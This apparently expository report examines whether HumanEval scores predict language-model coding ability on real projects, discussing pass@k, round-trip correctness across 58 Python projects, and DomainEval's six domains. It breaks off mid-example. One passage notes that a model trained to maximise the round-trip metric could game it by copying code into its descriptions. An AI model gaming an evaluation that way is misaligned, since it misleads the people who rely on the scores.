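# Do HumanEval scores predict how well language models code across real software projects and domains?

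## What HumanEval measures and what it would have to predict

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021 to measure how well language models write code. Each problem gives the model the opening lines of a function and an English description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and its score is the share of problems for which the finished function passes a handful of tests. For several years, this score was the standard way to compare language models at programming.

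Professional programmers mostly change existing software that is spread over many files and has its own libraries and conventions. That software may be an online shop, a game or cryptographic code. It is not obvious that these programmers can use a score on HumanEval's 164 small exercises to choose a model or to estimate how often it will succeed.

### The 164 problems

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval to test Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on Python code from GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. The training code came from 54 million public repositories (a repository is one project's files and their history), and GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources. More than ten public repositories, for instance, contained answers to contest problems from the site Codeforces.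 A model trained on a problem's solution can reproduce it without working anything out. Researchers call this contamination, and to limit it the team wrote all the HumanEval problems by hand. They conceded that this does not guarantee novelty. One problem asks whether a number is prime, an exercise that many people had already put on GitHub.

Every problem has a signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), a docstring (a plain-English description, usually with examples), a reference solution, and unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and check its result), averaging 7.7 per problem. Chen and colleagues compared some of the problems to simple software interview questions.

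The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes a problem called `count_distinct_characters` that shows the whole procedure. The model sees only the function's signature and docstring. The signature specifies that the function takes a string and returns a whole number. The docstring says to count the different characters in the string, ignoring case, and gives two examples: "xyzXYZ" should yield 3 and "Jerry" should yield 4. The reference solution is one line, `len(set(string.lower()))`, which converts the string to lowercase, removes repeated characters and counts the rest. Suppose a model leaves out the first step and writes `len(set(string))`. The five tests would then give the following results.

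| Input | Required answer | Answer of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| (empty string) | 0 | 0 |
| abcdecadeCADE | 5 | 9 |
| abcde | 5 | 5 |
| aaaaAAAAaaaa | 1 | 2 |
| Jerry jERRY JeRRRY | 5 | 9 |

The faulty program passes two of the five tests but gets no credit, because a solution must pass them all to count. The correct answer to the last test is 5 because the space counts as a character. The description doesn't specify this, so a model could reasonably leave spaces out, but its program would then return 4 and fail.

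HumanEval uses a test suite as its oracle, the part of an evaluation that decides whether generated code is correct. The main alternative in 2021 was to measure how closely the code resembled a reference solution, with a score such as BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts overlapping sequences of words. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for Codex's answers and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. This is a strong argument for running the code, though a program can pass the tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A later version of the benchmark, HumanEval+, keeps the 164 problems and adds more tests to each.

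HumanEval's functions stand alone, with at most a helper function printed above them. The model has no other files to read, no existing design to respect, and no vague complaint to interpret. Even within these limits, the original HumanEval paper found that the wording of a task mattered. It combined thirteen one-line string operations, such as reversing the order of the words or deleting every third character, into increasingly long descriptions. Codex had trouble with the long descriptions, though each operation was trivial. A HumanEval score therefore reflects performance on one kind of request, in which the description is short and complete.

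### From test runs to a score

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual measure, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, one generates n solutions to a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the number c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

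where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k solutions drawn from the n are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Chen and colleagues used n = 200.

The appendix of the HumanEval paper prints eight attempts by Codex at the prime-number problem, of which three are correct. Four of the five failures classify 1 as prime, although the problem description lists that case as an example, and the fifth is an empty placeholder. With n = 8 attempts and c = 3 correct, pass@1 is 1 − 5/8, or 37.5%, the share of correct attempts. For two attempts, the formula gives 1 − 10/28, about 64%. Computing 1 − (1 − 0.375)² instead gives about 61%, which is too low on average because it treats the attempts as draws with replacement from the eight, so the same failure can come up twice.

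The proper formula has no such bias. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that exactly i of the n attempts succeed is C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. Multiplying this by C(n − i, k)/C(n, k) and simplifying changes the coefficient to C(n − k, i). The terms then sum over i to (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that k fresh attempts all fail.

A model's HumanEval score depends heavily on k, the number of attempts it gets at each problem. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The one-attempt score, pass@1, is what people usually mean by "the HumanEval score". It is also the only one that resembles the situation of a programmer who asks once and has no ready-made tests to sort good answers from bad.

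Codex's score of 28.8% is an average across easy and hard problems, not its chance of solving each one. Chen and colleagues give that chance for three problems: 90% for adding one to every number in a list, 17% for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% for undoing a simple scrambling of letters. The same model would have scored differently on a different mix of easy and hard problems, such as the tasks in a software project.

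Chance enters too. Had the team written a different 164 problems in the same spirit, each model would have scored a little differently. The standard error gives the typical distance between the measured score and the score on an endless supply of such problems. For a score p on n problems it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 85% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points (the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 164), so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79.5% to 90.5%. If one model scores 85% and another 88%, the gap is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 3.8 points for two independent measurements. Because both models are tested on the same problems, comparing their results problem by problem can detect somewhat smaller gaps, but a lead of a point or two is still little evidence that one model is better at coding.

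More attempts per problem reduce only some of the variance in an average score. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents in business software, splits that variance into two parts. The part due to luck in each attempt shrinks with more attempts, but the part due to differences in difficulty between tasks shrinks only with more tasks. The second part is large when problems are as unequal as the three above.

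Neither part covers the error that matters most here, which is the difference between how a model performs on HumanEval and how it performs on, for example, a networking library or a game engine. The formula only describes what would happen with other problems like those in HumanEval. The difference can't be calculated from the 164 problems alone, so measuring it requires testing models in both settings and comparing the results.

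### Level, order and choice

In this report, a project is one body of software with its own files, history and tests, usually in one repository. A domain is a kind of software, such as web development or cryptography, though researchers divide software into domains in different ways. A per-project evaluation set is a group of test tasks that come from a single project and are scored separately. The spread is how much one model's score varies across projects or domains.

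"Does HumanEval predict performance on real projects?" can mean three things. It can be about level, meaning whether a model that solves 85% of HumanEval will solve about 85% of the tasks in a project. It can be about order, meaning whether models that rank higher on HumanEval also rank higher on project work. Or it can be about choosing a model for one given project. The invented percentages below show how the answers can differ.

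| Model | HumanEval | Project 1 | Project 2 | Average of the projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

HumanEval ranks the models A, B, C from best to worst, the same order as their average scores on the projects, but those averages are 40 to 45 points lower than the HumanEval scores. The ranking also doesn't identify the best model for every project. Model A is the right choice for Project 1, but the team behind Project 2 would lose ten points by choosing it. The best choice differs because model A's score varies by 30 points between the projects while model B's stays the same, which the averages don't show.

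A wrong level is the least serious of these failures. If scores drop by about the same amount for every model, we can measure the drop and subtract it, and the models' ranking stays the same. A large spread across projects that differs from model to model is worse, because no single correction works for every project.

Researchers usually measure agreement in order with a rank correlation, most often Spearman's rho. One ranks the models on both tests, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes

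rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m(m² − 1))

for m models without ties. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1, while unrelated rankings give values around 0. In the invented table, HumanEval and Project 1 have a rho of 1. For Project 2, models A and B swap places, the squared differences add up to 2, and rho falls to 0.5. With three models, rho can take only four values, and two unrelated rankings will agree perfectly one time in six. A high rho from a handful of models therefore proves little. One from many models may also reflect nothing more than the distance between very weak and very strong systems, which nobody needed a benchmark to tell apart.

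A high rank correlation between two sets of scores also doesn't show that the scores themselves are close. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 60 benchmarks for saturation, meaning how hard it has become to tell the best models apart near the top of the scale, and sorted the ratings into five bands from very low to very high. Changing only the weight given to a benchmark's size in the calculation produced new ratings that had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the old ones, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

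### HumanEval in late 2026

In 2021, GPT-3 solved none of the 164 problems, and GPT-J, the best open competitor to Codex, solved about 11%. Five years later, the strongest models solve nearly all of them. In the summer of 2026, Li and colleagues ran current models on HumanEval+, which has stricter tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.24% and GPT-6 Astra scored 94.76%. This half-point gap is well within the standard error, which is about 1.7 points for scores that high. On the same study's business tasks, which involve no code repair or function writing, the two models differed by eight points.

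Akhtar and colleagues name HumanEval as an example of rapid saturation. They rated 29 of their 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, and found that saturation was worse among benchmarks with fewer test items. Model developers have also moved to other benchmarks. HumanEval is not among the nine coding benchmarks that Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, drew from the reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

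Researchers have been slower to stop relying on HumanEval. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks*, called pass@k a classic metric, and in September 2026 the dataset's Hugging Face page, which OpenAI (2022) maintains, showed a count of about 300,000 downloads. Some new studies still use no other benchmark. Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used all 164 problems to compare six ways of arranging several model calls into a team, with roles such as analyst, tester and debugger. The more elaborate teams wrote code that was 50 to 130% more complex but no more often correct, and the paper offers this to practitioners as a reason to prefer lean arrangements. That may well be good advice, but an analyst who draws up a plan can contribute little to a one-line function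 and might be more useful in a project of a thousand files. Ashrafi calls the function-level study a controlled baseline and leaves whole repositories to later work, so it remains open whether the advice, like HumanEval scores themselves, carries over to larger projects.

HumanEval's successors share this limitation. Their tasks are much closer to professional work, but people still select them from a limited number of sources. Five of the nine benchmarks in the recent model reports also have fewer tasks than HumanEval, and the smallest has 34. At a score of 50%, 34 tasks give a standard error of 8.6 points, which doesn't account for any differences between the tasks and a given team's software.

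Much of the direct evidence comparing HumanEval scores with results on real projects comes from 2023 and 2024 models. The scores in those studies are long out of date, but the studies still have some value. Their findings on how much a model's score varied between projects, and whether HumanEval predicted that variation, can be tested on newer models.

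## Fifty-eight Python projects tested by describing and rewriting code

A well-kept software project already contains working code and tests that check it, which is most of what a HumanEval problem needs. It usually lacks a plain-English description of each piece of code for a model to work from, and paying programmers to write thousands of descriptions is expensive. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, avoided this expense by having the tested model write the descriptions itself. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, all at Google DeepMind, used the method to score two models separately on each of 58 Python projects.

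### The round trip

The method needs a source file from a project whose tests all pass. It then has five steps.

1. Choose a passage in the file, made up of one or more whole statements.
2. Show the model the file and ask for a short English description of the passage.
3. Delete the passage and put a TODO comment (a programmer's note about unfinished work) in its place, containing the description.
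4. Ask the same model to write the code that the comment calls for.
5. Run the project's tests. The trip succeeds if they all pass.

Allamanis and colleagues call the describing step the forward task and the rewriting step the backward task. The round-trip correctness, or RTC, of a passage x is the average result over everything the model might write in both steps:

RTC(x) = E_y [ E_x̂ [ sim(x̂, x) ] ]

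Here y is a description that the forward model produces from x, x̂ is the code that the backward model produces from y, and E is the average over possible outputs. The function sim measures whether the old and new code do the same thing. With tests as the oracle, it is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Averaging over every possible description is impossible, so the average is estimated by sampling a few, having the model write code from each, and taking the share of successful round trips.

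In most of the experiments, the researchers generated three descriptions of each passage and one rewrite from each description. They let the descriptions vary but kept the rewrites close to the model's most probable output. They also cut descriptions off at 128 characters so that wordy models would have no advantage over terse ones.

One of the paper's examples comes from more-itertools, a library of tools for looping over data. Its function `unique_in_window` goes through a series of items and returns those that have not appeared recently. It keeps a queue of recent items, `window`, and a count of how often each one occurs in the queue, `counts`. The deleted passage runs when the queue is full. It looks up the oldest item without removing it, then lowers that item's count by one, or deletes the count if it was one. Gemini Pro described the passage in three ways.

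| Gemini Pro's description, in paraphrase | Tests |
|---|---|
| `to_discard` takes the first value in `window`. If its count is 1, remove the value, otherwise lower the count. | Fail |
| If the window is full, discard the oldest element and update the counts. | Pass |
| `to_discard` equals the item at a certain position in `window`. | Fail |

One trip in three succeeded, so the passage scores 1/3. The successful description is not the most exact of the three. Its phrase "Discard the oldest element" suggests removing the item from the queue, whereas the original code only reads it. The difference is harmless because the queue has a fixed maximum length and drops its oldest item anyway when the next one arrives. Comparing the new code with the original as text would have penalised it, but the tests rightly accepted it. The description in the top row follows the original almost line by line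 but doesn't say where to remove the value from, and the code written from it failed. The description in the bottom row gives the wrong position and omits the tally.

Sometimes a model can fill the gap without any description, because the surrounding code makes the missing lines obvious. To measure this, Allamanis and colleagues repeated the backward step with a comment that contained only "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the result:

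lift(x) = RTC(x) − E_x̂ [ sim(x̂, x) ], with x̂ written from the empty comment

If a model succeeds on 60% of trips with its own descriptions and on 45% with the empty comment, the forward lift is 15 points. A negative lift suggests that the descriptions confuse the model. A lift near zero means either that the descriptions contain nothing useful or that the code was so easy that no description could help.

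### Agreement with HumanEval and ARCADE

Before applying the method to new projects, Allamanis and colleagues checked it on two benchmarks that have human-written descriptions. For HumanEval, they removed the docstring from each problem, then had the model describe the reference solution and rewrite the function from that description. They did the same with ARCADE, a set of data-science tasks in notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. The table gives the results in percent, with the lift in percentage points.

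| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval RTC | HumanEval lift | ARCADE pass@1 | ARCADE RTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | −0.2 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 3.7 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 12.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 11.1 |
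| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 30.4 | 24.8 | 15.1 |

RTC and pass@1 agree closely. Their Pearson correlation, which measures how near the points lie to a straight line, is 0.96 on both benchmarks. The paper also gives Spearman correlations of 0.90 for HumanEval and 0.81 for ARCADE, but these figures match Kendall's tau, a different statistic that compares the models two at a time. The seven models make 21 pairs, and RTC and pass@1 disagree about the order of one pair on HumanEval, which gives a tau of (20 − 1)/21, or 0.90. Spearman's formula gives 0.96 for HumanEval and 0.93 for ARCADE, so the published figures understate the agreement. The pair ordered differently on HumanEval is Gemini Nano 2 and the strongest PaLM 2 model, whose RTC scores differ by 0.6 points. Chance alone could explain that disagreement, because the scores had a standard deviation of 1.11 points when the researchers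 ran the HumanEval experiment ten times.

Seven models are still very few, and a correlation of 0.96 from seven points has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.99. The models also differ widely in ability, with HumanEval scores from 19.5% to 75.6%, which makes a high correlation easy to get. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) ranked 16 models by how often a model's own programs for the same task behave differently from each other. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong, so the chance of disagreement is at most twice the chance of error. This measure, which uses no reference solutions, had a rank correlation of at least 0.92 with pass@1 on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. Since two very different methods both reproduce the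 HumanEval ranking, reproducing it is weak evidence of how well either would work on other software.

Allamanis and colleagues consider whether both scores merely rise with model size. They note that the two scores still rise together across the three PaLM 2 models, which have the same number of parameters. This is some evidence against that explanation, but three models are too few to rule it out.

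Despite this agreement, RTC scores on HumanEval are lower than pass@1 scores, ranging from 36% to 68% of them depending on the model. Allamanis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors introduced when the model describes the code, and to the examples of inputs and outputs that HumanEval's docstrings usually include but the model's descriptions may not.

Gemini Nano 2 and the strongest PaLM 2 model have nearly equal RTC scores but different lifts. Subtracting lift from the RTC score shows that Nano 2 solved about 15% of the problems from an empty comment, compared with 8.5% for the PaLM 2 model. The models could still see the function's name and arguments, and a name such as `count_distinct_characters` reveals most of the task. A model that had seen the problem in training would need even less information. DeepSeekCoder solved only about 10% from an empty comment and got most of its score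 from its descriptions.

In the same table, HumanEval ranks models in mostly the same order as ARCADE, a data-science benchmark. Across all seven models, pass@1 on the two benchmarks has a rho of 0.89. DeepSeekCoder, the HumanEval leader, is only 0.6 points behind the best model on ARCADE. But a data-science team using HumanEval to choose between StarCoder2 and Gemini Pro would have picked the wrong one, because StarCoder2 is 17 points behind on HumanEval and 7 points ahead on ARCADE. The comparison is imperfect because the HumanEval scores for the Gemini models, StarCoder2 and DeepSeekCoder come from a public leaderboard, not the researchers' own runs.

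### From 77 projects to 5,961 passages

Allamanis and colleagues then collected 77 open-source Python projects with permissive licences and test suites that ran and passed. These include the web frameworks Flask and FastAPI, an RSA encryption implementation, a parser for database queries, a library that finds dates in text, and a command-line chess game.

The researchers drew random passages of 32 to 384 characters from the code that each project's tests execute, favoring longer passages. Because statements in a program can be nested inside other statements, a single line can belong to many possible passages, so they weighted the draw to keep such lines from appearing too often.

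A test can execute a line without checking what it does, so the researchers deleted each passage in turn and reran the tests. For roughly 40% of the passages, the deletion changed no test result. The researchers discarded these because a model could have passed the tests by writing nothing. They aimed for about 100 passages per project and dropped every project that yielded fewer than 80, which left 5,961 passages from 58 projects.

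This procedure needs no human annotation, so a company could apply it to its own code. Unlike HumanEval, it also places the model inside a real file, with existing names and conventions to follow. But the deletion check only shows that the tests fail when the code is missing. A replacement with a subtle mistake may still pass, so a project with lax tests will look easier than one with strict tests. Some of the variation in scores between projects may therefore come from the tests rather than the models.

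The 58 projects also cover a narrow range of software. The original 77 are mostly libraries and tools for building other software, and many of them process text or organise data. Few are finished applications, and all are written in Python. All of the code is public, so the training data of a model trained on GitHub may include these projects in full.

### The spread between projects

The researchers tested Gemini Pro and Gemini Nano 2, a much smaller model that Google designed for phones. Scores varied widely between projects. TheAlgorithms, a collection of textbook algorithms written for teaching, was among the highest-scoring projects. The lowest-scoring was jedi, a library that code editors use for autocompletion and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The forward lift also varied widely, so easier-to-guess gaps in some projects don't fully explain the spread.

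TheAlgorithms is much like HumanEval, with short functions that do well-known things and depend on little other code. The code in jedi analyses other programs and relies on concepts that the project defines, often in other files. A model that sees only the file around the gap has to guess at concepts defined elsewhere. If this is why the models do worse on jedi, HumanEval tests them on the sort of code they handle best, and its scores would lead a jedi developer to expect too much of them. Unfamiliarity with the code is a weaker explanation, since jedi is a popular library and was probably in both models' training data.

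Allamanis and colleagues conclude that benchmarks confined to a narrow domain don't capture how differently a model performs in other domains. This is true of the level of performance, almost by definition, because HumanEval gives each model one number, and one number can't describe 58 different results. The differences between projects are also large.

Comparing two models can't establish the stronger claim that HumanEval leads people to choose the wrong model. Two models form only one pair, and these two have HumanEval scores 30 points apart, 63.4% and 33.4%. A gap that large will probably persist on most projects, and if it does, the comparison won't show how well HumanEval ranks models with similar scores. Running all seven models from the validation on the 58 projects would have given 21 pairs per project, including several close ones. Each extra model would have required 17,883 descriptions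 and the same number of rewrites and test runs.

The scores are nearly three years old, and both models are from the first Gemini generation. Better models should score higher on every project, and the differences between projects will tend to shrink as the easiest ones approach 100%. The order of difficulty may last longer, but confirming that would require a new run.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

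The two Gemini models' scores on the 58 projects have a correlation of 0.75. If the correlation were 1, projects that were hard for one model would be hard for the other in exact proportion. At 0.75, some projects may suit one model unusually well, so a team might need its own evaluation to choose a model. But random error in the scores would also lower the correlation, even if the models' true abilities varied together perfectly across projects.

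With 100 passages, a project score of 40% has a standard error of at most 4.9 points. The error is that large only if each passage's three trips all end the same way, and it is somewhat smaller if some passages have mixed outcomes.

The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, published a correction for this effect in 1904. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus an error. The reliability R of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between projects:

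R = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the observed scores)

If the two models' errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, they increase the variance of both sets of scores but not their covariance. The observed correlation is then too small by a known factor:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities recovers the true correlation. The result depends on how widely the project scores vary. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across projects for both models, and each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. Each model's reliability is then 1 − 24/225, or 0.89, and the corrected correlation is 0.75/0.89, or 0.84.

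This correction probably goes too far, because the errors are not independent. Both models worked on the same passages. If the random draw from a project happened to pick unusually hard ones, both scores fell together, and this shared bad luck raises the observed correlation. With equal reliabilities R and a correlation c between the errors, the relation becomes

r(observed) = R × r(true) + (1 − R) × c

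The next table solves this for the true correlation under several assumptions.

| Assumed standard deviation of project scores | Reliability | True correlation if c = 0 | True correlation if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 15 points | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 20 points | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Noise could explain nearly all of the disagreement between the two models only if the projects differed little and the errors were independent. The wide spread that Allamanis and colleagues found makes the lower rows more plausible, and the right-hand column is more plausible because the models shared the same passages. A true correlation of about 0.8 seems a reasonable guess. With only 58 projects, the observed 0.75 also has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.84.

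Even a correlation of 0.84 leaves differences that matter when choosing a model. If each model's project scores had a standard deviation of 15 points and the errors were independent, the gap between the two models would vary across projects with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.9 points and true differences one of about 8, which combine to 10.6 because it is the variances that add. If two models had equal averages, a typical project would then favour one of them by several points, and the averages would not show which.

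A team that tests models on its own project faces the same noise. With 100 passages from one project, the difference between two models has a standard error of almost 7 points if the errors are independent, and almost 5 if they correlate at 0.5. A five-point lead would be weak evidence in either case. Using 400 passages would halve the standard error.

### Describing and repeating an edit

Allamanis and colleagues also tried the round trip on edits, since programmers spend much of their time changing existing code. They took 1,000 random examples from CodeReviewer, a dataset of changes that developers made on GitHub after a reviewer's comment. The model described the change between the old and new versions of the code, then had to reproduce the new version from the old one and its own description. There were no tests to run, so they counted only an exact match with the developer's version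 as a success.

Gemini Pro succeeded on 12.9% of round trips and Gemini Nano 2 on 5.2%, the same ranking as on HumanEval. Having a description raised their success rates by 12.4 and 4.8 points, respectively, so the models could hardly ever guess an edit without one.

When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions with the reviewers' original comments, the scores rose to 19.4% and 11.7%. They caution that these comments are often poor guides to the edit. In one example, the reviewer asks the developer to check whether a program called JMeter has finished, but the recorded edit replaces the address "localhost" with "127.0.0.1". All three of Gemini Pro's descriptions named the right change and led back to the exact edit. Human comments still worked better on average than the models' descriptions, so the describing step seems to have at least partly lowered the scores in this experiment.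 Exact matching also lowered them because it rejects correct edits that differ in wording, and longer edits have more chances to differ. Nano 2's successful outputs averaged 303 characters, while its failures averaged 454.

Later work examined changes that affect several linked documents at once. Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti (2026) found in *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs* that models could detect a change in one document and still fail to carry it over coherently to the others.

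### What a failed trip can mean

A failed round trip doesn't show whether the model described the code badly or wrote bad code from a good description. Allamanis and colleagues list this among the method's limits. They considered using one model for all the descriptions, but its wording might suit some code-writing models better than others. Testing each model on its own descriptions avoids that problem, but it lowers the scores of a model that codes well and explains poorly, even though programmers who write their own requests don't need the model to explain code.

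Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, adapted the method to grade descriptions. They had 11 models summarise functions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code from every summary. When they replaced Gemini with either of two other models as the code writer, the scores of 1,000 summaries moved by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.88 or 0.89. The wording problem that Allamanis and colleagues feared therefore looks fairly small for current models. Describing ability also varied less than one might expect. Phi-3.5 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 0.82 for the correctness of its summaries, against 0.88 for Gemini. If the same held for the models of 2024, most of the differences in their RTC scores would come from writing code, as one would want. But Dristi and Dwyer's task was easier than summarising a fragment of jedi, because they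 used stand-alone functions, many of them from HumanEval, and didn't limit summaries to 128 characters.

Another limit is that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the code instead of describing it, then copying it back. Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely with ordinary training, but they expect it to happen if developers train a model to maximise RTC. The cap on description length only partly prevents this, since a 32-character passage fits four times into a 128-character description.

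Milder forms of copying don't require such training. Dristi and Dwyer noticed that Gemini's summaries often list the implementation step by step and reuse words from the code, which makes it easier to regenerate the right behaviour. The descriptions of the more-itertools passage that mention `to_discard` by name also reuse the code's wording. People who ask for new code usually state what it should achieve, because the steps don't exist yet. A high RTC score may therefore partly reflect descriptions that are more detailed than a programmer's request would be. The extra detail raises scores and errors in the descriptions lower them, but these effects may not cancel out. RTC scores are better suited to comparing projects or models than to estimating how often a model will satisfy a real request.

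Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, gave 15 models the code of four compression algorithms and asked them to work out compressed and decompressed texts. The models often handled each direction correctly by itself but failed to get back to the original text, even with an algorithm that only replaces repeated characters with a count. Such failures should be less common in RTC, because it accepts any code that passes the tests, while the compression task requires an identical text. Still, they are a reason not to read a low RTC score as proof that a model can't write the code.

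The opposite inference, from a successful round trip to a correct description and rewrite, is safer but also needs an assumption. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), which trained a model to write the chip-design language Verilog, used round trips to select training examples. It includes a proof that if a round trip is certain to preserve the code's meaning, the description and the rewrite are both correct, provided that descriptions and code correspond in a strict, deterministic way. Ordinary English rarely meets that condition. For example, Gemini Pro's description of the more-itertools passage was loose, but it succeeded because the surrounding code made up for it.

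The method has had mixed results in formal mathematics, where researchers use round trips to check whether a model has translated a statement correctly into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues in which the round trip had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed errors) of 0.65, while the competing check had 0.85. Software with good tests suits the method better, because running code is a more reliable way to check that its meaning survived than comparing two formal statements. But nobody has compared RTC scores on the 58 projects with human judgments or human-written requests. The evidence that RTC tracks coding ability comes from HumanEval and ARCADE, which are the kind of narrow benchmark RTC was meant to go beyond.

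## Six programming domains built automatically from project tests: DomainEval

Allamanis and colleagues tested only two models, enough to show that scores vary widely between projects but not whether many models rank in the same order across different kinds of software. *DOMAINEVAL* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks from 91 Python projects, sorted into six domains. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and open models such as Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. The 72 scores, one for each model in each domain, make it possible to separate differences between domains that all the models share from those specific to one model.

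### From a project's tests to a task

The domains are computation, network, basic operations, visualization, system and cryptography. Zhu and colleagues copied Python projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and assigned each project to a domain based on its topic labels and README file. They gave each function the same domain as its project, whatever the function itself does.

Projects rarely list which functions their tests check, so the pipeline works this out from the code. It parses the code into syntax trees, which represent a program as nested parts. It then looks for functions or classes that have "test" in their name and contain an assertion, a statement that raises an error if a condition is false. It traces each function call in these tests to the function's definition in the project, even if that is in another file. Each function it finds this way becomes a candidate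 task, and all the tests that call the function become its oracle, the check for whether a solution is correct.

Each candidate's reference code must then run in an isolated environment, together with the imports, class definitions and constants it needs, and contain no banned keywords. The function must be 3 to 100 lines long. Zhu and colleagues also wanted important functions, and they treat the existence of tests as a sign of importance because engineers tend to test critical code.

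Finally, Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, writes a description of each function. It is prompted as if preparing a coding interview and told to give the function's purpose, inputs and outputs without revealing the tests. Each tested model receives this description and the surrounding code, with the function's body masked out. All 12 models work from the same descriptions, so a model is not penalized for explaining code poorly, as it can be in round-trip correctness, where each model works from its own descriptions. However, Qwen2-72B is one of the 12 and may follow its own wording more easily.

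The pipeline produced 2,454 tasks with 5,892 test cases, an average of 2.4 per task, compared with 7.7 in HumanEval. 1,705 of the tasks are in the computation domain, because projects such as NumPy and pandas contain many thoroughly tested functions.

### The scores

The models had one attempt at each task for pass@1 and five for pass@5. The table shows the results in percent.

| Domain | Projects | Tasks | Average pass@1 | Lowest and highest pass@1 | Average pass@5 |
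|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 15 | 1,705 | 82.4 | 75.5 to 90.4 | 88.6 |
| Network | 11 | 256 | 61.6 | 53.1 to 70.3 | 65.5 |
| Basic operations | 12 | 107 | 59.3 | 44.9 to 69.2 | 65.6 |
| Visualization | 18 | 186 | 46.7 | 34.9 to 59.7 | 52.9 |
| System | 16 | 100 | 37.5 | 19.0 to 51.0 | 44.8 |
| Cryptography | 19 | 100 | 33.1 | 12.0 to 43.0 | 40.3 |

The average score in computation is 49 points higher than in cryptography, far more than the standard error of about 5 points for a score on 100 tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst domains is widest for Llama-2-13b-chat, which scores 80.9% in computation and 12.0% in cryptography. The narrowest gap, for Phi-3-medium, is still 40 points.

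Because scores vary so much between domains, the overall score depends on how the domains are weighted. Zhu and colleagues weight them equally, which puts the average model at 53.4%. If each task had equal weight, computation would dominate and the average would be 72.7%. Neither average comes close to describing performance on both numerical and cryptographic libraries.

Extra attempts raised the scores in every domain but barely narrowed the gaps between domains. On average, the standard deviation of a model's six scores fell from 18.3 points with one attempt to 17.7 with five, and it rose for four of the 12 models. If bad luck caused most of the failures in cryptography, five attempts should have solved many of the failed tasks. But the attempts were fairly similar because Zhu and colleagues generated them at a low temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), so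 this is fairly weak evidence against luck.

### Two programs that failed

One cryptography task is to write an attack on RSA, an encryption method whose public key includes a number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Someone who also has the private key can recover the primes. For a toy key with N = 3233, the two keys can be used to calculate that p + q = 114. The primes are the solutions of x² − 114x + 3233 = 0. The discriminant is 114² − 4 × 3233 = 64, so the primes are (114 ± 8)/2, or 61 and 53.

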